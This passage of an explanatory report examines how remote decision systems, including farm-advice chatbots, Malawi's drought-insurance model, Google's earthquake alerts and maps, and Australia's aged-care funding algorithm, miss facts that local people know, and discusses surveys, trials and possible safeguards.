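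Such a rule would not reveal lead pipes beneath homes that the model wrongly rated as safe. The city could have estimated how many there were by reserving a tenth of its digs for randomly chosen homes that the model rated as low risk. This would also have reassured some of the residents whom crews kept passing over. Federal inspectors could walk a random sample of waiver track shortly after a railroad's own visit. Any faults they found would show what weekly inspections were missing, including kinds of fault that no geometry system measures.

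## Surveys, pilots and early trials of AI farm advice

The planting service sends farmers a date but collects little information from them. With a farm chatbot, a farmer could mention a collapsed drain, or the chatbot could ask about drainage. Since 2023, developers have built several such services on language models for small farms in Africa and India. Kenya has roughly one government farm adviser for every 1,000 farmers, so many growers would get no advice without a chatbot.

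### How a chatbot answers a farmer

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes a bean grower in Embu County, Kenya, who phones to ask when to plant because the rains are late. Speech recognition software turns her question into Swahili text, and a translation model turns that into English. Another program identifies the crop as beans and requests a weather forecast. A language model finds planting advice for beans in a library of vetted documents and combines it with the forecast to write an answer. Software translates the answer into Swahili and reads it aloud, five to eight seconds after she finishes speaking.

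Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, because the system retrieves documents before generating an answer. It gives developers some control over what the model draws on, but Collis and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee safe advice, since the software can retrieve the wrong passage or the model can add something that no document supports.

Farmer.Chat, a service from the non-profit organisation Digital Green, works in much the same way. In *Farmer.Chat* (2024), Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues describe a version in which users chose a crop and then asked questions by text, voice or photograph. The system rephrased each question using the earlier conversation, split it into smaller questions and ranked the passages it found for each. Outside services supplied weather forecasts and diagnosed plant diseases.

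Facts about a particular plot can enter at several of these steps, and can also go missing.

| Step | What can enter | How local facts go missing |
|---|---|---|
| The farmer asks | Crop, location, symptoms, recent work on the field | The farmer doesn't know which facts matter |
| Speech recognition and translation | Whatever the farmer mentioned | The software mishears or mistranslates a word |
| Weather and soil data | A local forecast, soil type from a map | One value covers both wet and dry corners |
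| Photograph | Visible damage to leaves or fruit | The picture leaves out roots, drains and past spraying |
| Document search | Advice for the region and crop | The documents describe typical fields |
| Follow-up | Corrections and answers to questions | The chatbot never asks |

Translation errors can change the subject of a query. In the Indian pilots, software misrecognized a Hindi pronunciation of "mushroom" and translated it as "mosquitoes", so the system searched for the wrong thing. Some spellings of the Hindi word for paddy rice came out as "money".

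The last row of the table matters most for the blocked drain. In February 2024 Farmer.Chat began offering follow-up questions that users could tap, and these soon made up over 45% of interactions at busy times. But these were questions for farmers to ask the chatbot, so tapping them gave it no information about the field. Collis and colleagues write that language models still need to get better at asking users for missing information, which fits the poor results on the farm-advice test described earlier.

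A clearly worded question can still need a follow-up. Singh and colleagues had GPT-4 score more than 20,000 user questions for clarity from 1 to 3. "Coffee spraying" got the lowest mark, and "When is the time to plant corn?" got the highest. The corn question looks complete, as does the earlier one about sowing a dry field on Thursday. A chatbot that asked for details only when the wording was vague would not follow up on either, so it would never find out about the drain in the sowing case.

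Developers could instead have the chatbot ask a few set questions for each kind of decision. Before recommending a planting date, for example, it could always ask whether water stands in the field after rain. One of the services in the Kenya and India pilots stores details of each user's farm so that it doesn't have to ask for them again. Stored answers can become outdated, though, so the service would need to repeat the drainage question each season.

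### What satisfied users can tell researchers

The Gates Foundation paid for the pilots in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, and GIZ, the German development agency, ran them. Five teams built services, including Farmer.Chat, between 2023 and 2025. *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2025) reports a telephone survey of 824 farmers and 20 farm advisers. The research company 60 Decibels conducted the survey, drawing names at random from the services' contact lists.

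Survey respondents rated how likely they were to recommend the service on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers subtracted the percentage who answered 6 or less from the percentage who answered 9 or 10. The average score was 60, which could mean that 70% answered 9 or 10 and 10% answered 6 or less. Other digital farm services that the same company surveyed scored 26 in Kenya and 40 in Bihar.

The people who answered were not typical small farmers. About 30% had a university, polytechnic or other higher qualification, and 78% had a smartphone. Many people on the contact lists could not remember the service, so interviewers had to call more numbers. Someone who has forgotten a service probably didn't find it very useful, so leaving such people out would raise the score. A third of the farmers found the information hard to understand, and this was more common among those with less schooling.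 The score for ordinary smallholders may therefore be lower than 60.

Even a perfect sample would show only what farmers thought of the advice. A farmer can like an answer at first and find out at harvest that it was wrong, or never find out. One farmer in Kenya told Singh and colleagues that Farmer.Chat's answers were "100% correct". Another had used its advice to treat a cow with lumpy skin disease and was pleased to have saved the vet's fee. Cows often recover from the disease anyway, so her satisfaction is weak evidence that the treatment worked.

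Users of Virtual Agronomist, another African chatbot, reported yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of farmers who did not use it. This comparison does not show by itself that the chatbot raised yields, because its users may have had better land or more money for fertiliser to begin with.

The main reason farmers in the survey gave for not recommending the services was incomplete or irrelevant information. Half of the farmers who had not applied the advice said they could not get or afford the necessary supplies, so their not applying it does not show that the advice was agronomically wrong. A chatbot could ask whether a farmer can get and afford a product before recommending it.

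Expert ratings have a similar limitation. Agronomists in the pilots rated several language models' answers to farm questions highly, with no statistically significant differences between the models. The test had 114 open-ended questions, and the researchers found it hard to write any with a single right answer, because the answer often depended on what the farmer had grown before, how much fertiliser was already in the ground and what the household could afford. An agronomist reading an answer at a desk lacks those facts too, and could give full marks to advice that would ruin a particular field.

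Farmer.Chat left about a quarter of questions unanswered in the 2024 study. Two-thirds of those were farm questions that its library had too little information to answer. Declining to answer for that reason is sensible, but it does not protect the farmer with the drain, because the library has plenty of advice on planting maize.

### The sesame field in Chuzhou

In July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer named Wu lost 150 mu (about 25 acres) of sesame near Chuzhou in eastern China after spraying it with a mixture that a general-purpose AI app had recommended. Reporters from the Chinese outlet Litchi News read his chat log, and ifeng Anhui reprinted their account in *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026). The broadcaster Baixing Guanzhu identified the app as Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, in *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026).

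Wu had used the app for over a year to decide when to spray and fertilise. He doubted it at first, but the answers seemed sound and he began following them without checking. On 10 July, according to Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds*, he asked about weeds in a rice paddy and then about clearing weeds and pests from his sesame together, adding that he wanted to use a drone. The app gave him a full plan for spraying sesame from the air with two herbicides and two insecticides, and Wu followed it across the whole field. By the next day the seedlings were dying faster than the weeds. The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer's entire sesame crop* (2026) put his loss at an estimated 150,000 yuan.

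One of the herbicides, fomesafen, kills broadleaf weeds in soybean fields. Sesame is also a broadleaf plant (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops*, 2026). Farm technicians told Litchi News that growers can use fomesafen on some other crops if they aim it at the weeds, but spraying a whole field would certainly kill the crop. In IT Home's *67岁农民大伯误信AI推荐除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), technicians said farmers must never use it on sesame.

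This was a plain agronomic error. The crop and the drone ruled out the plan, and both were mentioned in the conversation. A competent technician in another province could have rejected the plan without seeing Wu's soil or knowing his drains. Wu was on site and had the final say, but deferring to him would not have helped because he did not know what fomesafen does to sesame.

The most direct safeguard would have been to check each chemical against the crops on its official label. A fixed rule can do that without machine learning or questions to the farmer. The company's customer service told reporters that the app had no knowledge base of its own and combined public information from the internet. When Wu asked the app afterwards what had gone wrong, it correctly identified fomesafen as the cause. The dead seedlings made that question easier, but the app might have given the same answer if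 asked beforehand whether any chemical in the mixture could harm sesame.

There may have been no good way to do what Wu wanted. *Status and suggestions for weed control in sesame fields in China* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that growers had far too few suitable herbicides and that broadleaf weeds were a common problem. It would have been better to tell Wu that no single spray was safe to recommend and refer him to someone qualified. Anhui has a public farm hotline, 12316, staffed by agronomists, and its townships have technicians who visit fields.

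Referring every question to the hotline would overwhelm it, but whole-field herbicide spraying is easy to single out because the possible loss is large and permanent. If the time everyone spends on a call is worth 50 yuan and the call could prevent a loss of 150,000 yuan, the call is worthwhile whenever its chance of preventing that loss is above one in 3,000.

Wu could also have sprayed one mu first. The damage appeared within a day, so a trial patch would have limited his loss to about 1,000 yuan. Slower-acting chemicals would need a longer wait. Some Farmer.Chat users in Kenya routinely tested advice on a small part of their land, and told Singh and colleagues that they came to trust it after doing so.

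Small print at the top of the chat warned that AI answers could contain mistakes. Wu told reporters that he had never noticed it, and that a reminder in the plan itself to be careful would have prevented the loss. But the same warning had appeared above a year of useful answers, so, like a confidence score that is identical for two different fields, it could not help him tell the bad answer from the good ones.

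Choosing the next crop for such a field, by contrast, can require local knowledge. In *2025年春耕备耕植保工作要点*, the agriculture department of Heilongjiang, a province in the far north-east, advises against planting maize, rice, sunflowers and many other crops within a year of a high dose of fomesafen. A photograph or an ordinary soil map would not show the spraying, but the farmer could easily report it. A chatbot that recommends a crop without asking about earlier herbicides could therefore give advice that is good in general but wrong for that field.

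### Randomised trials in three countries

Three randomised trials are testing whether farm chatbots change what farmers do and earn. None of their registry entries contains results yet.

| Country | Size | What the trial compares | Due to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 600 villages, 3,000 households | Farmer.Chat, a motivational video, both or neither | March 2027 |
| Nigeria | 240 villages, 1,680 households | Four versions of chatbot advice and training | December 2027 |
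| Ethiopia | 317 villages, about 2,600 households | Training for farm advisers, with or without encouragement to introduce farmers to the app, or no training | January 2028 |

The Kenyan trial described in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate and colleagues, 2025) assigns 150 villages to each combination, so researchers can measure the app's effect without relying on farmers' impressions of it. They will look at farming practices, yields and income over two growing seasons. Average results could be good even if the advice was wrong for particular plots. Random site checks, like those suggested for the planting service, could find those errors.

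Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, are testing two ways to get an AI app's advice to farmers. In some villages only the government's farm advisers learn to use the app, while in others the advisers also encourage farmers to use it themselves. An adviser who knows the area might catch a recommendation that doesn't suit it, but farmers with the app can ask about their own plots at any time.

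The Ethiopian trial may be too small to detect modest benefits. The researchers calculate that it can reliably detect only rises in farm revenue of about 21% or more. If only a third of households in a village used the app and nobody else benefited, those households' revenue would have to rise by 63% to raise the village average by 21%. The service could therefore be useful even if the trial finds no significant effect on revenue.

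### Telling farmers how uncertain the returns are

The Nigerian trial is the most relevant to dividing decisions between a remote system and a farmer. In *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo (2026) give every household a chatbot that advises on fertiliser for maize. The chatbot gives the comparison group a single estimate of the return, and for the other three groups it also describes how the return could vary with harvests and prices.

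Suppose fertiliser for one field costs $50. In a season of good rain it adds $120 worth of maize, and in a dry season it adds $20. If good rain has a 60% chance, the average gain is:

0.6 × $120 + 0.4 × $20 − $50 = $30

A chatbot that gives only the $30 figure makes the purchase look sensible for everyone. But the farmer loses $30 in four seasons out of ten, and a family already in debt might reasonably refuse. Refusing would be a judgement about risk, as in the Mexican fertiliser trial, and would not show that the farmer had misunderstood the advice.

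The separate figures also let the farmer use local knowledge. For example, if a low-lying field floods whenever the rain is good, fertiliser might add only $30 of maize in those seasons. The farmer can replace the $120 with $30 and see that the purchase now loses $24 on average. With only the single estimate, the farmer could not tell which assumptions about rain it was based on or how much to adjust it. Participants in the demand-forecasting experiment had a similar difficulty until they learnt which facts the algorithm used.

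Farmers may need practice before they can use such figures. One of the three groups also watches a short video about risk. Another plays an investment game with real rewards. Players choose how much fertiliser to buy, see the result and are encouraged to ask the chatbot about the odds. Comparing these two groups should show whether practice works better than explanation.

Every household in the trial has a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether having one is better than having none. It will also be a weak test of whether the stated chances are right. Villages in the same region share much of their weather, so 1,680 households in one dry season provide little evidence of whether dry seasons come four times in ten.

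### Turning farmers' drought signs into data

Some local knowledge concerns the weather of a whole district, so researchers can test it against records. In a 2022 study, Ileen Streefkerk and colleagues used interviews and group discussions to collect the signs by which farmers in Malawi anticipate drought. They matched the weather-related signs with measurements and examined how to combine them with seasonal forecasts. This is a form of asking people on site, because the farmers supply the indicators and a model calculates the forecast.

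Suppose, as an example of such a test, that farmers report that a cool October comes before a dry season. Records for 30 years contain 10 dry seasons, and a cool October came before 7 of them and before 5 of the other 20 seasons. The chance of a dry season was then 7 in 12 (58%) after a cool October and 3 in 18 (17%) after any other. The sign looks useful, but it improves the forecast only if the existing model does not already take October temperatures into account.

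Researchers who test many signs on a short record will find some that fit by luck, so a sign should also predict seasons that were not used to choose it. Some signs, such as when a certain tree flowers, may have no written record, and farmers would have to start logging them before anyone could test them.

A sign that passes testing can help farmers who never knew it. It may track something instruments can measure, as did the oak leaves New England settlers used to decide when to plant maize. A changing climate could make the sign unreliable, so the forecasters would have to keep checking it.

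### Forecasts that changed farmers' minds

Farmers cannot observe next month's rain, however well they know their land. The economist Fiona Burlig and colleagues tested the value of a long-range forecast in a randomised trial of 250 villages in Telangana, in southern India. Farmers in some villages received a forecast of the monsoon's arrival well before it was due. The forecast covered the whole region and did not come from a chatbot.

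The researchers had asked farmers beforehand when they expected the monsoon, so they could tell whether the forecast was good or bad news for each of them. The forecast changed farmers' beliefs and their decisions. Those who learnt that the rain would come later than they had thought planted less land, and those who learnt that it would come earlier spent more on supplies such as seed and fertiliser.

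The researchers could have missed much of this if they hadn't asked about expectations. If half the farmers in a village plant an acre less because of a forecast and the other half plant an acre more, the average change is zero even though everyone used the information. The chatbot trials face the same problem. Good fertiliser recommendations should lead some farmers to buy more and others less, so average spending is a poor measure of whether the recommendations helped.

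A wrong regional forecast also leads all the farmers who follow it to make the same mistake in the same season. When farmers rely on their own expectations instead, some plant too early and others too late. The forecasters should therefore publish how often earlier forecasts were right and give a range of likely dates, so that a farmer who cannot afford to lose the seed can wait for the rain.

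## Inquiries into failures in disaster warning and relief

In 2015 the government of Malawi bought drought insurance for the coming growing season. The payout depended on a model that used satellite rainfall data to estimate how many people a drought had affected. A severe drought followed, and the model estimated that it had affected 20,594 people. In May 2016 the government, UN agencies and charities assessed the drought on the ground and found that 6.5 million people needed food aid.

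The seller was African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union with its own insurance company. The most detailed account of what went wrong is *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid that draws on interviews with officials, farmers and the insurer. ActionAid thinks poor countries should spend the money on other kinds of protection, but it let the insurer and the government comment on a draft.

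### How the model turned rainfall into people

The model, Africa RiskView, is a chain of fixed formulas and uses no machine learning. The table shows the chain as Reeves describes it for Malawi.

| Step | What the model assumed or calculated | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Satellite estimates, added up over ten-day periods | Dry days within a period |
| Sowing | Maize starts growing once 20 mm falls in ten days | Seedlings that die in a dry spell straight afterwards |
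| Soil | The ground absorbs 95% of rain and carries over up to 50 mm | Heavy rain running off hard, dry ground |
| Crop | Maize needs water for 120 to 140 days | Faster-growing maize, and extra thirst in hot weather |
| Drought | A district counts if its crop did worse than the median of the last five seasons | Recent dry years, which lower the standard |
| People | Fixed data on poverty and farming convert the shortfall into people affected | Rising food prices and losses from the year before |

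The last step was to convert people into money, at about $42 each. Malawi had paid a premium of $4.7 million. In return it would receive about 27% of any modelled cost above $58.58 million, up to a limit of $30 million:

payout = 0.27 × (modelled cost − $58.58 million)

The cost passes that threshold at about 1.39 million people. The model estimated 20,594 people, who would have cost less than $0.9 million, so the policy paid nothing.

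### The wrong maize

The insurer later commissioned a household survey from researchers at the Lilongwe University of Agriculture and Natural Resources. They found that about 60% of the maize planted was a hybrid that ripens in 90 days. The model assumed slower-ripening local varieties throughout the country.

A simplified example shows how that could hide a drought. Suppose both kinds of maize need 40 mm of water in every ten-day period. Enough rain falls in every period except the fourth to the seventh, which get 10 mm each. The quick maize grows for nine periods and receives 240 of the 360 mm it needs, or 67%. The slow maize grows for 13 periods, so it also gets the later rain and receives 400 of 520 mm, or 77%. If 75% is normal for the district, a model set up for slow maize detects no drought where the quick maize has failed.

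When the insurer corrected the growing period, the estimate rose from 20,594 people to about 2 million, which produced a payout of $8.1 million. At least part of the remaining gap between 2 million and 6.5 million exists because the two figures measure different things. The model is meant to isolate the effect of one season's low rainfall, while the assessment counted everyone who could not get enough food for any reason, including high prices and the previous year's floods and drought. Reeves objects that insurance designed this way is worth least when an earlier disaster has already weakened people, a problem with the policy's coverage that better maize data would not fix.

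The type of maize assumed in the model may not fully explain its low estimate. The model placed all 20,594 people it counted as affected in two central districts, although the field assessment found the south worst affected. Reeves reports that when the insurer first tried hybrid maize in the model, the number of people rose but stayed too low for a payout. It is unclear why the later run, which used the university's findings, produced such a different result.

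### Who knew

Millions of farmers knew what they had planted. Women in the districts of Rumphi and Nsanje told Reeves that local maize stood up better to drought, while hybrids yielded more when the rains were good. Government advisers, charities and a state subsidy scheme influenced which seed farmers chose. The scheme promoted hybrid seed and reached about 1.5 million farmers that season. So one part of the government was encouraging farmers to grow hybrids while another was helping to set up a model that assumed they did not.

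A group of government specialists had worked with the insurer to fit the model to Malawi. The insurer told Reeves that they had no up-to-date figures on maize varieties. Reeves replies that nobody should have been surprised by a change that the government and its donors had promoted so loudly. Both points can be true, since people can know that hybrids are spreading without knowing that they make up 60% of the crop, but the figure was easy to find once somebody asked for it.

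Farmers had no way to volunteer this information. The villagers Reeves met had never heard of the policy, so they could not have known that a computer was using assumptions about their seed.

Officials also had relevant experience, some of it sound. Malawi had earlier held drought contracts for four years, but they never paid out because they used a national average, so good rain in one region always offset drought in another. Officials therefore wanted separate cover for each region but did not get it. The insurer says the subject came up but was not thoroughly discussed. Officials also wanted to replace the satellite estimates with rain gauge readings, but this would probably not have helped, since the insurer later found that the satellite data agreed with ground measurements.

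### A check before the season

The obvious test of such a model is whether it reproduces past droughts. According to the insurer, the policy would have paid $15.6 million if Malawi had held it in 2014/15. On the terms of the 2015/16 policy, that corresponds to about 2.8 million people affected, which matches the official assessment for 2014/15. Anyone who had compared the two figures just before the 2015/16 season would have had good reason to trust Malawi's version of the model.

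The insurer itself suggested in an interim analysis that the mistake may have come from focusing on past droughts instead of current farming. Matching old seasons cannot reveal that farmers have since changed their seed, a form of distribution shift.

A better check would have started by finding which assumptions mattered most. Bavandi (2017), in *Risk Model Sensitivity & Robustness*, did this for the World Bank in a five-day review spread over the months around the payout. Bavandi varied one setting at a time and recorded how much the estimated losses changed. For large losses in Malawi, the length of the growing period had the largest effect, followed by the rule for when sowing starts and the amount of water the soil can hold.

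This kind of test shows what to check but not the right value. Most of the changes Bavandi tried lowered the estimated losses, so the test alone could not have shown that the policy was about to miss a drought. The next step would have been to ask farmers what they planted. If 60% of growers plant quick maize, a random sample of 100 will usually put the share between 50% and 70%, enough to reject a model that assumes none. Neighbours tend to plant the same seed, so a careful survey would need several hundred farmers spread over many villages. It would still have cost very little compared with the $4.7 million premium.

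This would have meant asking farmers for information rather than deferring to their judgment. Each farmer could have corrected one input to the estimate of how many people across Malawi would go hungry, but none could have made the estimate.

### From May to January

Malawi's plan for the insurance money assumed that a payout would arrive in May 2016, so that food distribution could begin by August. The president declared an emergency in April. The insurer announced the payout in mid-November and paid the $8.1 million in January 2017. The payout was about 2% of the estimated cost of the relief effort, which was by then $395 million.

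The parties disagree about what happened in between. African Risk Capacity's *Lessons Learned* (2017) says that the insurer recognised the problem immediately and began a technical review. A senior official told Reeves that the insurer's staff had refused a review and that the government had to take its case to the board. The trade publication Artemis also reports, in *African Risk Capacity in $8m parametric insurance payout to Malawi*, that the government disputed the result and asked for a reassessment. In September the finance minister told a newspaper that the two sides had agreed on $4 million, which sounds like a negotiated figure. The insurer denies negotiating and says it only agreed to correct the crop. It confirmed to Reeves that it had no set procedure for reviewing a decision not to pay, which must account for some of the delay.

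They also disagree about whether the model failed. In its announcement, African Risk Capacity (2016) said that the model "had performed as expected given its parameters" and that the case showed the importance of accurate data. Reeves quotes a private presentation in which the insurer was less confident and described a "perfect storm" of inaccuracies all pushing in the same direction. The formulas may well have worked as their designers intended, but the calculation was for the wrong crop, so the government did not get the drought protection it had bought.

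### What the insurer changed

The insurer now reviews each country's settings every year with government specialists. It can use different crops for different areas and several rules for when sowing begins. A checklist and a review committee are meant to ensure that the settings reflect current farming. These measures directly address the mistake in Malawi, provided somebody collects new facts for each review, since the previous year's figures would not show that farmers had since changed seed.

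Malawi stopped buying the insurance after 2016 but later returned. *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity* (Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model now treats the country's farming zones separately, and that people involved in Malawi consider it much improved. The policy paid out in June 2022. In August 2024 it paid Malawi $11.2 million after another drought, according to ABC News' *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought*.

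In 2019 the insurer also adopted principles for cases where the model disagrees with conditions on the ground. If an independent assessment confirms the mismatch, the insurer aims to pay within four weeks. The principles faced a serious test in 2021, when one of the satellite rainfall datasets deteriorated and the model missed a severe drought in four insured West African countries, Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Mauritania and Niger. The fault came to light because ground stations and other satellites had detected the drought.

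Correcting it still took months, because the insurer had to wait for the American agency that produced the data to confirm the fault and then persuade its own reinsurers to contribute. Ward and colleagues examined 16 drought payouts and found that the typical wait from the end of the season was 116 days, or 68 days excluding the cases in which the model had missed the drought.

An appeals process can create its own problems. Ward and colleagues found that some officials had come to see payouts as negotiable, which weakens this insurance's main advantage, a quick payment that nobody has to argue about. A government that will receive the money also has an incentive to overstate the drought. Requiring an independent assessment is a reasonable response, but it takes time.

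Mauritania's government distrusted the drought model enough to have a paragraph added to the document that records the model's settings. The paragraph stated that the government would do its own analysis and could appeal if the results differed. Officials there still felt they lacked the training to challenge the settings, and one told the evaluators, "we are at the mercy of ARC". The right to appeal is of little use if officials cannot tell which assumption to challenge. The evaluators repeated an earlier call for outsiders to review the model, and added that the review should consider alternatives for places where the model does not work.

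The next outdated assumption in Malawi could be the sowing date. *Anticipatory Insurance with African Risk Capacity* (Poole, Anand and colleagues, 2024) studied a new policy for Malawi and Zambia that pays when forecasts predict a drought, without waiting for the harvest. The policy relies on the same calculation of how much of a crop's water needs the rain has met. Interviewees said planting had moved later in some regions and farmers sometimes had to wait until December for rain. Bavandi had found that the rule for when sowing starts was one of the three settings that mattered most.

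Even a correct model does not guarantee early help. Malawi received the 2022 payout in June, but the first households did not get assistance until November, about when ordinary relief would have arrived. Ward and colleagues blame slow planning and procurement as well as the model. Phiri's *Climate insurance falls short* (2026) reports an October finding by Oxfam that disaster insurance still covers only a fraction of Malawi's losses.

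### Earthquake alerts in Turkey

An earthquake leaves only seconds to correct an estimate, compared with months for a drought. Google's earthquake alert system uses the motion sensors in Android phones. When many phones in one area begin to shake, a central server estimates the earthquake's location and strength, then alerts phones further away before the worst shaking reaches them. The two kinds of alert are "Take Action", which sounds loudly even if the phone is on silent, and "Be Aware", an ordinary notification for light shaking.

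On 6 February 2023 an earthquake of magnitude 7.8 struck southern Turkey before dawn. Google's Android earthquake alert system estimated the magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. It sent its loud "Take Action" alert to only 469 phones and a quieter alert to about half a million. The BBC reported in July 2025 that around 10 million people could have received the louder alert, some of them with as much as 35 seconds' warning. The type of alert mattered because most of them would have been asleep.

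The system lacked the earthquake's correct magnitude, which nobody on site could have reported to a distant server in the few seconds available. The phones had collected much of the necessary evidence, but the software analysed it incorrectly. Richard Allen and colleagues, who described the system in the journal *Science* in 2025, reran the earthquake with improved software, which produced 10 million of the louder alerts.

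Residents could have helped expose the failure afterwards. BBC reporters who visited the area in 2023 could not find anyone who had received a warning before the first earthquake, while Google maintained that the system had worked well. The detailed figures took more than two years to appear. Part of the difficulty is that a company can easily survey people who received an alert, but those it failed to alert have nothing to respond to. After each large earthquake, Google could send a short question to a random sample of phones in the affected area, whether or not it had alerted them.

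### A bridge that residents had reported

In September 2022 Philip Paxson drowned in Hickory, North Carolina, after driving off a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. His family sued Google and several property companies in September 2023. According to the lawsuit, he was following Google Maps on a dark, wet night, and there were no barriers or warning signs.

Unlike the Malawian farmers, people in Hickory knew that the remote system was wrong and could report it. According to the lawsuit, one resident used the app's "suggest an edit" feature in 2020 to report the missing bridge, and Google emailed two months later to say it was reviewing the suggestion. If that is right, Google had almost two years to act on the report before Paxson's death.

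A mapping company cannot close every road that one user complains about, because some reports are mistaken or malicious. But it could route drivers around a reported collapse until it has checked, because a detour around a small bridge adds a few minutes to some journeys, while leaving a collapsed bridge open can kill someone. A missing barrier is a separate failure that only people on site could fix.

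Wildfires leave less time to act. During the fires around Los Angeles in December 2017, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that police had asked drivers not to rely on navigation apps, which were sending them into burning neighbourhoods. The apps favoured those streets because they had little traffic, but they were empty because people had fled. Police and firefighters knew this, and an app that received their road closures automatically could have responded within minutes, whereas an app that waited for drivers to report the fire would have sent some of them towards it first.

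### Damage maps

After a hurricane, relief agencies use maps of damaged buildings to decide where to send help. Machine-learning models can produce these maps from satellite images, but they learn from labels people assigned to earlier images. In *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (2025), Thomas Manzini and colleagues checked such labels by comparing them with labels based on drone images of the same 15,814 buildings, which were hit by three American hurricanes. Drone images show much finer detail than satellite images.

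The two sets of labels disagreed on 29% of the buildings, and the satellite labels understated the damage by at least 20%. An agency relying on a model that reproduced its satellite labels perfectly would therefore still see some badly damaged homes classified as fine. The model's developers would not notice the error if they tested it against more satellite labels.

The comparison probably leaves out some damage because it uses drone images instead of a ground survey. Neither view from above shows a flooded ground floor under an intact roof. The family living there knows about it at once, and an inspector can confirm it in one visit. An agency could let residents report damage by phone. It could also inspect a random sample of the homes that the map marks as undamaged to estimate how many families it has missed.

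### When there is no time to ask

Local judgement can also delay a warning. Early on 29 October 2024, Spain's weather agency issued its highest warning for heavy rain in Valencia. Its forecasters use physical models of the atmosphere, so they do not need to be in the towns at risk. Regional emergency officials did not send an alert to residents' phones until after eight that evening, when water had already swept through several towns. More than 220 people died in the province. An investigating judge later called the alert late and its content mistaken. Regional leaders replied that the river authority had not told them in time how fast the water in one ravine was rising.

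Their reply points to a real gap, since a rain forecast does not show which street will flood. But waiting for that detail had a cost. Suppose a remote system is about to warn a town and could first ask somebody on site, who would always know whether the danger was real. Let p be the chance that it is real, F the cost of a false warning, and D the extra harm from the delay if the danger is real. Asking first is worthwhile only when:

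(1 − p) × F > p × D

If a false evacuation costs $2 million and a half-hour delay in a real flood costs $5 million, the system should ask the person on site first only when the chance of a flood is below about 29%. If that person is sometimes wrong, asking is worth less. In an earthquake, any delay uses up nearly all of the warning time, so the system should almost never wait for an answer.

Officials can act on the forecast alone if the first step is easy to reverse. A message telling people to stay out of basements and away from rivers does little harm if the flood does not come, so officials can send it immediately and consult people on site before ordering a full evacuation. They have more reason to consult people on site before opening a dam's floodgates, because they cannot recover the water once it is released.

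Forecasters can also consult mayors before an emergency. In the dry season, mayors can tell them which underpasses flood first, and they can agree on how much rain will trigger an alert without further discussion. The University of Valencia acted on the forecast and cancelled classes the evening before the streets flooded.

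## Inquiries into public services that shut out staff judgement

Home care in Australia allows far more time for consultation than a flood, when officials may have none. Assessing an older person with complex needs can take up to three hours, and an assessor who visits can see the kitchen, the stairs and the medicine cupboard. Yet since 1 November 2025, assessors have had no power to change the level of home-care funding that a computer calculates from the answers they enter.

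The Integrated Assessment Tool does the calculation. The federal government uses it in Support at Home, which pays for services such as cleaning, nursing and help with washing. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, the tool is a rules-based algorithm. Its last stage also uses regression equations, a simple kind of statistical model.

### From an interview to a budget

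An assessor visits or phones the older person and enters the answers in the tool. If the answers suggest a particular problem, the assessor can add any of 11 validated tests, covering areas such as mobility, memory and depression. The assessor then runs the algorithm.

In papers released under freedom-of-information law, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing describes three layers of calculation. The algorithm first works out what the person can and cannot do. It then assesses how well existing help meets the person's needs, for example whether a daughter already does the shopping. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a case more complicated than others with similar abilities and help. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but omit the regression equations used in the third.

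People who qualify for Support at Home get one of eight ongoing levels, each with a quarterly budget (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Support at Home program*, 2026). Trilogy Care's *Support at Home classifications 1-8* lists the yearly budgets as of November 2025, from $10,731 at level 1 to $78,106 at level 8. A separate algorithm decides how urgent the case is.

A second official, the assessment delegate, formally makes the decision. But if the algorithm produces level 5, the assessor must accept it and the delegate cannot approve level 6. In The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at Home decisions?*, a department official tells a Senate inquiry that the delegate provides a "check and balance" by confirming that the assessor has filled in the tool properly.

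Suppose an 84-year-old woman who lives alone tells an assessor that she cooks for herself, but the assessor notices burnt pans and a pile of unopened bills. These signs can affect her funding if they lead the assessor to answer a question differently or give her a memory test. If the assessor only describes them in a free-text box, they don't affect her funding, because the algorithm does not use free text. Assessors use those notes later, when they plan how to spend the budget that the algorithm has already set.

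The tool is therefore a thorough questionnaire. It fails when no question covers the fact that matters, or when the algorithm gives that fact too little weight. About 24% of assessments take place by phone, and a phone assessor would not have seen the pans. Letting assessors override the tool would probably help least in phone assessments.

### How the override disappeared

The tool grew out of a 2021 Royal Commission's recommendation for a single aged care assessment process. Early versions let people make the final decision. In a small 2022 trial, assessors interviewed actors playing older people and could override the tool's result. The department ran a three-month pilot from April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments.

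It hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to review the pilot data. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would operate alongside human funding decisions. The firm said it would be prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it directly affect anyone's funding, and understood that further tests would inform how much of the final decision a person would keep. It wrote that its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

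Taylor Fry also found little data on some conditions. Assessors gave very few memory tests in the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them of the tests' importance. Fewer than 3% of people (at most about 660) completed each of the depression and two incontinence scales, probably because few met the criteria for them. Such small numbers make it harder to estimate how much extra help these problems require. The department later revised the algorithm using more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, so the gaps in the pilot data do not prove that the current version undervalues these conditions.

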